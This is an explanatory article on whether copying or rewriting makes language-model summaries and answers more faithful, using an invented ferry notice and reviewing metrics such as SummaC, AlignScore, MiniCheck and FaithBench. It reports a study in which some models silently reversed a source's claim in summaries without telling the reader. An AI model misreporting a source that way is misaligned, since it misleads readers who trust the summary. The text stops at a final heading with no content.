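# Is copying from a source safer than rewriting it? Factual reliability in language-model summaries and answers

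## What do copying, rewriting and faithfulness mean?

Language models now do a good deal of people's reading for them. They shorten reports and medical notes, and they answer questions from documents that a user supplies or a search step fetches. A model can do this by copying passages out of the document, by restating them closely in new words, or by writing freely with the document as raw material. Researchers call copied text *extractive* and newly worded text *abstractive*. The two go wrong in different ways, and a small invented example is enough to show how. Suppose a local newspaper prints this notice, which will serve as the *source*, meaning the document that an output has to report:

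> The Harwick ferry stopped running on 3 March. The operator said it would resume service within two weeks if the harbour authority approved repairs to the north pier. About 400 people use the ferry on weekdays. The council is running a replacement bus, which does not carry bicycles.

A summary made by copying might consist of two of its sentences:

> The Harwick ferry stopped running on 3 March. About 400 people use the ferry on weekdays.

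A close paraphrase of the opening might run:

> Harwick's ferry ceased operating on 3 March. The operator has said that sailings will restart within a fortnight, provided the harbour authority approves repairs to the north pier.

And a free rewrite might run:

> A storm damaged Harwick's north pier and forced the ferry to stop on 3 March. A replacement bus now serves the route, though it does not take bicycles.

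A passenger would probably choose the free rewrite, because it explains what happened and mentions the bus, which the other two leave out. But it also adds a storm that isn't in the notice.

### Faithfulness and factuality

*Faithfulness* is the output's agreement with its source, and *factuality* is its agreement with the world. If a storm did crack the pier on the night of 2 March, the free rewrite is factual but unfaithful, because the notice doesn't state or imply that there was one. If the reporter got the date wrong and the ferry actually stopped on 4 March, the copied summary is faithful but false, because copying also reproduces the source's mistakes.

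Much of the vocabulary here comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, they had trained annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They count a summary as hallucinated if the document does not support every part of it. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported. They distinguish two types of hallucination by where the material comes from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the source. "The harbour authority stopped the ferry" would be one, because the notice mentions both the authority and the ferry but does not link them in that way. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from outside the source, like the storm.

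Some extrinsic additions are true. One article in the dataset, about a contest to become a candidate for mayor of London, never gave the year of the election. A model correctly added "2016", as did the journalist who wrote the original summary. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and are willing to accept it where it makes for a better summary. But more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong, which is a reason for caution. Those models were small by today's standards and the share may well be lower now, but a reader who has only the source still cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

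The word "hallucination" has since spread to cover almost any false output, which makes claims about it hard to compare. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should name the standard of truth it uses and the rule for settling conflicts between sources. Under their definition, an output is a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, and a claim that nobody can evaluate counts as unknown. The storm is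 therefore false if evaluators treat the notice as a complete account of events and unknown if they treat it as a partial one, but they often don't state which they have chosen.

The plainer term *unsupported claim* avoids this dispute. It covers any statement in the output, true or false, that the source does not support. *Elaboration* means adding connections, explanations or details that the source does not contain, and it tends to produce unsupported claims. The storm is a typical example, because the source does not say why the ferry stopped and a writer may be tempted to add a reason.

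### Omissions

An unsupported claim is visible in the output, so a suspicious reader can look for the word "storm" in the notice. Every word of the copied summary comes from the notice, but a passenger who relies on it will not find out about the bus. This fault is an *omission*, which means that the output leaves out something the source contains and the reader needed.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that when a summary omits a fact, there is no passage in the output to check. They assembled 80 pairs of summaries, identical except that one of each pair lacked a single fact, such as the reason for a decision, a qualification or a quantity. They tried eight automatic checks on these pairs, several of them their own adaptations of published methods. The best scored 0.640 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their own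 method alters the fact in the source and measures how far this lowers the probability that a model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should drop more if the summary contains the fact. This method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 across four models. But harmless rewording of the source also changed the probability, and a simpler version of the score fell to roughly 0.6 once they corrected for this.

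Every summary leaves out most of its source, so finding omissions requires first deciding which missing facts matter. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding gaps in hospital summaries, separately checks whether each sentence of the patient's record belongs in the summary and whether its content appears there. Only a sentence that belongs and does not appear is an omission. To decide what belongs, the system estimates the probability that a clinician would include the content, which it learns from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. The ferry notice has no such set of past summaries to learn from. Its clause about bicycles is trivia for most passengers, but it may be the only part worth reading for someone with a bicycle. Whether something counts as an omission therefore depends partly on the reader, while whether a claim has support can be settled from the source and the output alone.

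### Five points between copying and rewriting

Copying and rewriting are the ends of a scale, and most real outputs lie between them. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) defined five points on this scale for answers that cite their sources, and had people evaluate seven systems across it. The scale runs from a conventional search engine, which returns snippets of web pages, at the extractive (copying) end to a chatbot that answers without citations at the abstractive (rewriting) end.

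Their definitions use *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They divide an answer into units, usually sentences, and write uᵢ for a unit and Qᵢ for the set of source quotes it cites. Qᵢ ⇒ uᵢ means that the quotes entail the unit, so the unit conveys no more than the quotes do. Qᵢ ⇔ uᵢ means that each entails the other, so they convey the same information. The table applies each condition to the last sentence of the ferry notice.

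| Point on the scale | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Qᵢ contains exactly one quote, and uᵢ is that quote | The council is running a replacement bus, which does not carry bicycles. |
| Quoted | Qᵢ ⇔ uᵢ, and every quote in Qᵢ appears inside uᵢ, word for word and in quotation marks | Meanwhile the "council is running a replacement bus, which does not carry bicycles". |
| Paraphrased | Qᵢ ⇔ uᵢ | The council has put on a bus in place of the ferry, but passengers cannot take bicycles on it. |
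| Entailed | Qᵢ ⇒ uᵢ | The council has put on a bus. |
| Abstractive | Qᵢ ⇒ the cited claims in uᵢ, if there are any; uᵢ may also contain uncited claims | The council has put on a free bus. |

Worledge and colleagues illustrate their notation with an example that shows why the entailed point is useful. A user asks for the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon, and the answer is that Ganymede measures 5,268 km. The answer cites two quotes. One establishes that Ganymede is the largest moon in the solar system, and the other gives its diameter and compares it to Mercury. The answer needs both quotes but drops the comparison. It is therefore entailed and not paraphrased under the formal conditions, because the quotes guarantee the answer but nobody could rebuild the quotes from it. Most earlier research on cited answers aimed at the entailed point.

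When an answer quotes its source, the reader only has to check that the quote has not lost its context. If the answer is paraphrased or entailed, the reader also has to compare its wording with the source's. At the abstractive point on the scale, some claims may have no citation to compare with.

A summary can meet any of the five conditions and still leave out information from the source. The entailed version omits the warning about bicycles but meets its condition, because one-way entailment allows omissions. The paraphrased condition forbids omitting anything from the quotes the system cites, but none of the five conditions governs which quotes it chooses. The copied summary of the ferry notice therefore meets the strictest condition in the table even though it leaves out the bus.

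In most writing on summarisation, "abstractive" describes any output in new words, including a careful paraphrase. On this five-point scale, it refers only to the last point, where the output may include uncited claims.

### Measuring how much an answer copies

Deciding whether a quote entails a sentence requires a human reader, a program trained to recognise entailment, or an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score another model's output. Counting copied words requires only string matching. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced two such counts to compare how editors at 38 publications summarise their own articles. The procedure goes through the summary from left to right. At each word, it finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the source, marks that run as a copied fragment, and continues from the word after it. A word with no match counts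 as new.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, apply the same counts to answers. In their notation A is the answer, |A| is its length, and f is a copied fragment of length |f|. Coverage, κ, and density, δ, are then:

κ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|

δ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the answer's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average, over all the answer's words, of the length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. The calculation squares each fragment's length before adding, so one long fragment raises density more than several short ones with the same total length.

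A ten-word answer drawn from the ferry notice might read, "The operator has now approved repairs to the north pier." It has two copied fragments, "The operator" (two words) and "approved repairs to the north pier" (six words). The words "has" and "now" are new.

κ = (6 + 2) / 10 = 0.8

δ = (6² + 2²) / 10 = (36 + 4) / 10 = 4.0

If the eight copied words were scattered singly through the answer, density would fall to 0.8, and if they formed one unbroken run, it would be 6.4. Coverage would be 0.8 in both cases. An answer copied in a single piece has a density equal to its length, so density has no fixed maximum and it makes sense to compare it only between answers of similar length. Coverage can overstate copying, because a single shared word counts as a fragment and almost any two English texts share "the".

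The ten-word answer is also wrong. According to the notice, the harbour authority has to approve the repairs and has not yet done so. Grusky and colleagues warned that words borrowed from an article can convey ideas that are not in it when they are reordered, so they added density to coverage. Density helps, but this answer is unfaithful despite its fairly high density, because both scores measure wording rather than meaning.

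A third figure, the *compression ratio*, compares the length of a summary with the length of its source. The notice has 48 words and the copied summary has 16, so the ratio is one third. Grusky and colleagues divide the source length by the summary length, which would give 3. Both conventions are in use, so readers need to know which one a paper follows to interpret its ratio.

### Retrieval and reasoning

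Often a search step, rather than the user, picks the source. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), this step fetches passages relevant to a question, and the model answers from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In older systems, a designer fixes in advance when the search runs. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer, agentic systems, in which the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. Some systems also shorten the fetched text before the model reads it, which is called *context compression*.

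On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the fetched passages contained the right answer. A system limited to copying would have scored zero on these cases. The correct answers were factual but may not all have been faithful to the passages, since some may have come from clues in the passages and others from what the model had learned in training. A user would have no easy way to tell which.

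A *reasoning model* generates internal reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes this as a way to plan, compare alternatives and solve problems with many steps. The *reasoning budget* is how much of this reasoning the model may do. Developers can set it as a number of tokens (the word-pieces that models read and write) or as a level of effort. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation, the company's newer models accept only effort levels. On its older models, the token number is a target, and the model may use far fewer tokens.

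A larger token budget can help a model do much better on hard problems. In *ORBIT*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work at four levels of effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its average output grew from about 2,700 tokens to 13,500, and its average score on tests of mathematics and expert knowledge rose from 54.0 to 71.7. Those tests require the model to work out something that isn't in the question, whereas everything a summary needs should already be in the source. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, therefore describe summarising as compressing information rather than deriving it. They also distinguish implicit reasoning, which a reasoning model does internally, from explicit reasoning, in which the prompt sets out intermediate steps such as picking out the key sentences before writing.

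## What is the argument for compression over creative reasoning?

Yuan and Zhang write that summarisation "requires accurate compression instead of creative reasoning". If so, a model that reasons at length about a document does unnecessary work and may have more chances to make mistakes. Yuan and Zhang don't set out the steps of their argument, but it seems to run as follows.

1. *Everything a summary needs is already in the source.* This holds when the reader wants to know what a document says. It fails when the reader asks something that the document only implies.
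2. *A statement that the source does not support is a fault.* This holds if the standard is faithfulness. A reader who cares about factuality may welcome a true addition.
3. *A model that composes freely may introduce such statements.* This needs a route by which outside material gets into the output, and the resulting errors have to be common enough to matter.
4. *More reasoning means more free composition, and it gives the summary nothing it needs.* This holds if the model uses its reasoning to produce new material. If it uses the reasoning to choose what to include, or to check a draft against the source, more of it could reduce errors.

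The conclusion is that a model should shorten the source accurately, and should reason and add as little as possible. Recommending copying requires a further premise, that keeping the source's words is the most reliable way to keep its meaning. Long and colleagues argue for this premise. They want models to quote the original sentences because a model can make mistakes when it paraphrases them.

The only direct evidence for Yuan and Zhang's sentence comes from summaries of one how-to article about cutting vegetables into thin sticks. The article recommends a length of 2–3 inches for vegetables that will be cooked and allows longer pieces if they will be eaten raw. One system summarised the article in chunks and combined the results, and it applied the 2–3 inches to everything. Another extracted the key sentences before writing, and it lost the final cutting step. A plain prompt and GPT-5,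 a reasoning model, both largely kept the article's conditions. The first failure came from splitting up the text and the second from filtering it through a copying step. The example therefore gives little support for copying, and GPT-5's success makes it a weak argument against reasoning.

Yuan and Zhang kept that sentence in both versions of their paper but changed the claims around it. They contrasted faithful compression with "creative over-thinking" in the abstract of their December 2025 preprint, and advised in the conclusion that future systems should prioritise compression. The version published in July 2026 drops that advice, and its abstract says that effective reasoning should preserve faithful compression and not induce "over-elaboration". Yuan and Zhang thus no longer treat the thinking as the problem and object instead to what it may add. This position is easier to defend, especially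 as they had by then added a test on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which larger reasoning budgets had mixed effects.

### Three separate claims

It is easy to run three claims together here:

- (a) copying beats paraphrase;
- (b) less reasoning beats more;
- (c) staying within the source beats elaborating.

(c) is close to true by definition if faithfulness is the only measure. It is an open question if we instead measure whether readers end up well informed. Any one of the three claims can then be true while the other two are false, as hypothetical models summarising the ferry notice can show.

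Suppose a model tends to drop the "if" when it paraphrases, so passengers expect a ferry within two weeks whatever the harbour authority decides, but keeps the condition when it copies sentences. More reasoning helps it pick the sentences passengers need, and anything it adds, such as directions to the nearest bridge, is correct and useful. For this model, only (a) is true.

A second model paraphrases accurately, and its paraphrases are short enough to leave room to mention the bus, which copied sentences would crowd out. Its additions are also correct. But it tends to reproduce details wrongly after long reasoning, and here it misstates the date as 13 March. Only (b) is true of this model.

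A third model also paraphrases accurately and briefly but invents storms when it elaborates. It uses extra reasoning to check its draft against the notice and correct mistakes. Only (c) is true, and the best summary comes from letting the model reason at length and use its own words, but not add anything. This may be the most realistic of the three cases. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, reasoning models were the most faithful on average, although GPT-5's faithfulness scores fell as its reasoning effort rose.

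Each claim therefore needs its own experiment:

| Claim | What to vary | What to hold fixed | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Copying beats paraphrase | Whether the model copies or rewords | Model, source, reasoning budget, length limit | False or unsupported statements, and omissions |
| (b) Less reasoning beats more | The reasoning budget | Model, source, prompt, length limit | The same |
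| (c) Staying within the source beats elaborating | Whether the model may add material | Model, source, reasoning budget | Whether the additions are true, and what readers understand |

Comparing a reasoning model with a different model is a poor test of (b), because their training also differs. A correlation between copying and faithfulness is weak evidence for (a), because models might copy more from documents that are easy to summarise.

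### Why copying limits error

The main argument for copying is that a sentence copied whole cannot contain a name, a number or a predicate (what a sentence asserts about its subject) that the source sentence lacked. A paraphrase of "The Harwick ferry stopped running on 3 March" could get the place, the event or the date wrong. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, observe that wrong entities and predicates are the most frequent fault in abstractive summaries and "can never happen within extracted sentences".

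Errors can still enter a copied summary in four ways:

- **Selection.** The system may leave out the bus.
- **Adjacency.** Sentences that were apart in the source can seem connected once they stand together. A sentence that begins "That is why" will attach itself to whatever now comes before it.
- **Lost context.** On its own, the notice's second sentence mentions "the operator" but gives no clue to what it operates.
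- **The source itself.** The ferry may really have stopped on 4 March.

The structural guarantee applies to whole sentences. "The operator said it would resume service within two weeks" appears word for word in the notice, but it omits the condition on which the promise depends. As the copied pieces get smaller, the system makes more decisions about where to cut and what to join, and the result is more like a rewrite.

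The guarantee also holds only if the copy is exact. A model told to quote still generates the quotation one token at a time and can get it wrong. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can produce. Once the model opens a quotation, the software finds every place in the preceding text that matches the words quoted so far. It then allows only the tokens that come next at those places, or the end of the quotation. This makes the copy exact, though the passage may still be irrelevant. The preceding text also includes the model's own earlier reasoning, so an exact copy could reproduce a mistake the model made there.

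### How free writing lets errors in

What a model learned in training influences every token it writes. A model that explains the ferry's closure in its own words may draw on the usual causes, such as storms and strikes. This influence is the main mechanism proposed for both (b) and (c), because reasoning and elaboration both produce words that the source does not determine.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for this mechanism inside Llama-2-7B-chat, a small and now old model. Attention heads carry information forward from earlier text, and some specialise in copying. Feed-forward layers store much of what a model learned in training. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 drew less on the source in answers with hallucinations than in truthful ones, while the later feed-forward layers contributed more. Disrupting the copying heads or amplifying those layers also affected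 the model's predictions of truthful answers more than doing the same to other heads or layers. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) likewise links faithfulness to the activity of heads that copy from input to output. Consistent with this, models that Long and colleagues trained to copy came to rely less on memory, while their internal representation of the source hardly changed.

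If models were simply repeating facts from memory, though, their wrong answers should often be those facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. All nine models did worse on questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed. Familiar material evidently helps models reason about a document. But only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, were the real-world fact, so memory rarely supplied the wrong answer directly in this test.

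Memory may interfere more when the source contradicts something the model has learned firmly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair share a template, but one makes a claim the model accepts and the other makes a conflicting claim. Llama-3.1-70B summarised 69.6% of the conflicting documents faithfully when asked directly, and 54.3% when asked to reason step by step first. Some models reversed the source's claim without telling the reader. In smaller models, step-by-step reasoning led to hedges and open disclaimers instead. Zahraei and colleagues trace much of the problem to preference training, which teaches a model to favour some kinds of answer over others. These results support (b) for some larger models when they summarise sources they are inclined to correct. They may not carry over to ordinary documents like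 the ferry notice, which makes no claim a model would dispute.

Reasoning can also make copying less accurate when memorized facts play no part. Whitecross and Rahimi gave models a long list of keys, each paired with a random string, and asked for the string paired with one of them. On lists of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 80.6% of the time when the prompt named the key, but only 27.1% when it first had to solve a maths problem to find the key. Most of this drop did not come from mistakes in the maths. When the researchers used cases where the model had solved the problem correctly, and supplied the key and the start of the right entry, it still completed the string correctly only 40.7% of the time. They suspect that the model's own reasoning text distracts it. They tested only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

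Some evidence also suggests that more reasoning leads to longer output. *Reasoning or Not* (2025) compared models that summarise dialogue and found that reasoning models generally wrote longer summaries than other models on three English datasets. A longer summary has more room for elaboration, but it may just include more of the source, so length alone doesn't show a link between (b) and (c).

### Objections to the argument

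Some tasks do require inference. A passenger might ask, on the day the notice appears, whether the ferry or the replacement bus will take them and their bicycle. No single sentence in the notice answers this, so the model has to combine the closure of the ferry with the bus's ban on bicycles to conclude that neither will. Reasoning can help a lot with questions like this. On Tighidet and colleagues' reasoning questions, a version of the small model OLMo-3 trained in step-by-step reasoning scored 15.0 percentage points higher than a version without that training on the real documents, and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones. However, more reasoning did not always improve accuracy. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, answered 90.75% of all the questions about real documents correctly at low reasoning effort, 94.25% at medium and 92.67% at high.

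Defenders of (c) can reply that a valid inference stays within the source, since the source entails it. Whether an evaluator agrees depends on the rules they follow. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs judges to accept a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails its claims, and to reject it when in doubt. A judge following these instructions might reject a correct conclusion that takes several steps to reach, so an experiment that uses them could make reasoning look less faithful than it is.

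A system that copies still has to judge which sentences matter, and for whom, and it may need to reason to judge well. Zhang and colleagues cite research on the news media in which filtering and selection alone produced bias. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants both copying and minimal reasoning, because copying prevents errors of wording but does not improve the choice of sentences. The system that left out the last step of the vegetable-cutting instructions made its error when selecting sentences.

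Finally, copying passes on the source's mistakes, as Long and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. But Zahraei and colleagues point out that some tasks consist of reporting what a source says, whether or not it is right. For instance, a clinical note should record the symptoms a patient describes even if they conflict with medical knowledge. Their scoring allows a model to add a disclaimer if it reports the claim unchanged and keeps the disclaimer separate and explicit. A model with information that the ferry had stopped on 4 March could give the notice's date and then add that other records disagree. That would be an elaboration, but the reader could see which part came from the notice.

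## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures favour copied text?

To test any of these claims, researchers have to find the unsupported statements in hundreds or thousands of outputs. Human checking is slow and expensive, so most experiments use a program. This is a particular problem for claim (a), because if the program scores text higher for sharing words with its source, copying will look safer than paraphrasing whether or not it is.

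### Scores that search for support

Several common scores use an entailment model, which takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. These models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences and do badly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model compared a whole source with a three-sentence summary and put the probability of entailment at 0.91, even though the source did not support the summary's last sentence.

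Their solution is to compare sentences. Write Eᵢⱼ for the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N for the number of summary sentences. The simpler version of SummaC finds the best match in the source for each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

In the example, the best matches are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises it to 0.985. Deleting one of the two remaining sentences would then barely change it, because the formula doesn't account for what the summary leaves out. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the probabilities for each sentence. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across six datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

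AlignScore follows the same plan with larger pieces of the source. As Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) explain in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, takes the score of the best-matching chunk for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. A chunk holds several sentences, so AlignScore can give credit for a summary sentence that combines facts from two of them. But small changes in how a claim is written can change its score sharply. For a source about mountains "about 2,000 ft" high, changing "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a claim lowered its score from 0.98 to 0.02. Misspelling "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze" lowered another score only from 0.99 to 0.97.

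*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a small model to check one sentence at a time against a document, including sentences whose support is spread across the source. For the training data, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, which support the fact only when combined, and then wrote a document that included them. Leaving out one of the two sentences produced a document that no longer supports the claim. The best version averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on ten datasets, against 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4, which cost over 400 times as much to run.

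### Scores that read the whole output

Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* (HHEM) scores the whole output against the source, from 0 to 1. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, uses a commercial version to rank language models on a public leaderboard, and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. The open version can give a low score even when the output uses the same words as the source. Given the source "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", it scores the sentence "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" at only 0.05.

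An LLM judge reads the source, the output and a rubric (written instructions on what counts as support and how to score it). Depending on the rubric, the judge gives one score for the whole output or a verdict on each claim. FaithJudge, which Vectara introduced in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. Judges are flexible, but *Trust but Verify*, a survey of these methods by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), warns that a judge's verdicts can change with the prompt or from one run to the next.

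Researchers check all of these programs against human labels. In the most detailed kind of labelling, people mark the exact words at fault. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, had annotators select every suspect span in a summary, explain the problem and, where possible, link it to a passage in the source. Each span received one of three labels:

- *unwanted*, for a clear hallucination that contradicts the source or that neither the source nor general knowledge supports;
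- *benign*, for a clear addition that is true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept;
- *questionable*, for a case on which people may differ.

The worst label in a summary then became the label for the whole summary.

Even experts find faithfulness hard to judge. When FaithBench's annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.749 on a scale where 1 is perfect, counting only the labels "consistent" and "unwanted", but it was lower when the borderline labels were included.

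### A copied "he"

Suppose the newspaper that printed the ferry notice follows it with this item:

> Tom Hale chairs the harbour authority. He opposes the pier repairs. Martin Reed runs the ferry company. He has offered to pay half the cost.

A system copies the first and last sentences:

> Tom Hale chairs the harbour authority. He has offered to pay half the cost.

Any reader will think that Hale made the offer. SummaC's table of probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

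| Source sentence | Tom Hale chairs the harbour authority. | He has offered to pay half the cost. |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Hale chairs the harbour authority. | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| He opposes the pier repairs. | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Martin Reed runs the ferry company. | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| He has offered to pay half the cost. | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each copied sentence has an identical match in the source, so the summary scores 0.99. A correct rewrite might be "Martin Reed, who runs the ferry company, has offered to pay half the cost." No single source sentence both names Reed and mentions the offer, so the rewrite's best match could score well below 0.99. The misleading copy would then score higher than the accurate rewrite.

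AlignScore would probably accept the rewrite, because the whole item fits in one chunk. It would probably accept the copied sentence too, because it scores each summary sentence without the sentence before it. *MiniCheck* has the same limitation, which its developers acknowledge. They tried having GPT-4 rewrite claims to make sense alone, which here would turn "He has offered" into "Tom Hale has offered", a claim the checker could reject. On their benchmark this lowered average accuracy slightly, from 74.7% to 74.1%, perhaps because few of the errors there involve a pronoun separated from the person it refers to. HHEM and LLM judges at least read the two copied sentences together. Zhang and colleagues built EXTEVAL specifically to detect faults in copied summaries.

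Some evaluators have treated copied text as faithful by definition. A 2023 FAQ for Vectara's *hallucination leaderboard* includes the question of whether a system that just copies and pastes would score 100%. The answer begins "Absolutely as by definition such a model would have no hallucinations". That is true if each sentence is read on its own, but two copied sentences can together imply something false that neither says alone, as with Hale's supposed offer.

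### Do the scores track overlap?

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested two older entailment-based scores, FactCC and DAE, against human ratings of news summaries from 16 systems, one of which copies the first three sentences of each article. FactCC's correlation was 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, a measure of copying. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Some correlation with density is expected, because the more extractive summaries in this collection tended to be more faithful, but both scores correlated much more strongly with density than with the human ratings.

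Durmus and colleagues then measured how often each score correctly ranks the more faithful of two systems higher. They repeated the test on systems with high faithfulness ratings and a density below 30, where differences in copying are less useful for telling systems apart. They also trained their own score to judge faithfulness while making density hard to predict from its internal representation.

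| Method | Correct, all pairs of systems | Correct, faithful and less extractive systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Score trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Within the narrower group, both established scores did worse than chance. The last row suggests that much of the problem comes from training and that developers can reduce it, but 59.2% is still too low to rely on when choosing between two good systems.

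Newer scores are better but have related faults. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as shared word pairs, shared names and length. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six scores they tested, including AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, did worse on hard summaries. This result is only suggestive, because mislabelled summaries will also tend to land in the hard group, and no score can do well on those.

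In a more direct experiment, they edited summaries with known errors in two ways. One edit was a human correction of the error, and the other left the error in and added an irrelevant sentence from the source. The added sentence raised most of the scores about as much as the correction did, or more. Averaging alone can produce this effect. Adding a copied sentence that scores 0.99 to the SummaC example above raises the summary's score from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the unsupported sentence is still there.

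Cues other than shared words also distort these scores. A sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date scored 0.33 on AlignScore, but 0.76 after Ramprasad and Wallace added "The summary entails the information the document discusses".

The GPT-4o-mini judge was mostly unaffected by these tricks, but when the source contradicted well-known facts, it sometimes rated a true but unsupported summary above one that reported the source correctly. This happened in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. This bias works against copying, because the judge can mark down a faithful copy of a false source.

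The evidence that faithfulness measures favour copied text is strong for older scores and for methods that average over sentences, but weaker for LLM judges. Lamsiyah and colleagues also say that entailment-based scores in general tend to penalise unfamiliar paraphrases.

### Harder summaries from newer models

The scores are also less accurate on summaries by more recent models. In Vectara's tests, HHEM's open version had a balanced accuracy of 76.6% on summaries by older systems such as BART and Pegasus, but 64.4% on summaries by GPT-4, Llama 2 and others of that generation. It caught only 32% of the summaries with hallucinations in the second set. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports that the commercial version caught at least 75.8% in every subset, so reliability can differ greatly between versions of the same detector.

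FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries written by ten models from 2024 or earlier, is harder still. Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries popular detectors often disagreed about. The best detector, RAGAS, which uses GPT-4o to check an output claim by claim, scored 62.3%. GPT-4o judging whole summaries scored 56.2% with a simple prompt and 52.2% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The larger AlignScore model scored 52.0%, and the MiniCheck model that had averaged 74.7% on its developers' benchmark scored 50.1%. For most detectors, the most common mistake by far was labelling an unwanted hallucination as consistent.

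These figures overstate how often detectors fail in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues picked cases that are difficult for detectors. The figures are more relevant to comparing two good systems, because neither makes obvious errors and the result depends on errors that are hard to detect.

FaithBench also shows how much a model's error rate and ranking can depend on what counts as an error. If only unwanted hallucinations count, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries were faulty, and the model tied for third place among the ten tested. If questionable and benign hallucinations count too, 83% were faulty and it ranked seventh. An experiment could therefore support or contradict claim (c) depending on whether it counts harmless additions as errors.

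### What a fair comparison needs

A longer summary has more chances to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a summary with 15 has about a 26% chance. An average over sentences doesn't show this difference. Experimenters should report it alongside a yes-or-no verdict on the whole summary, because the verdict alone can make longer summaries look less reliable per claim than they are.

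Holding length fixed creates another difficulty, because a paraphrase can often fit more facts into the same number of words. Experimenters should therefore list in advance the facts that readers need, then count how many each output conveys correctly.

Evaluators should also measure coverage and density, which show whether the copying system really copied more than the other one and help test the score for bias. Suppose ten of 100 copied summaries and ten of 100 rewritten ones contain errors. The detector flags three of the faulty copied summaries and two error-free ones, for a total of five. It flags seven of the faulty rewritten summaries and nine error-free ones, for a total of 16. Copying then appears about three times as safe, although the two are equally reliable. A single accuracy figure for the detector would not reveal this bias. Finding it requires human labels on a sample of both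 kinds of summary.

Annotators should read each summary whole, since someone who checks sentences one by one will pass the copied "he" just as SummaC does. Yuan and Zhang found a gap between an LLM judge's ratings and people's, so an LLM judge is not a safe substitute for human annotators. Human labels have their own bias, though. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that annotators agree less about highly abstractive summaries, so a comparison should give agreement separately for copied and rewritten text.

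## Does copying more of the source make an output more faithful?

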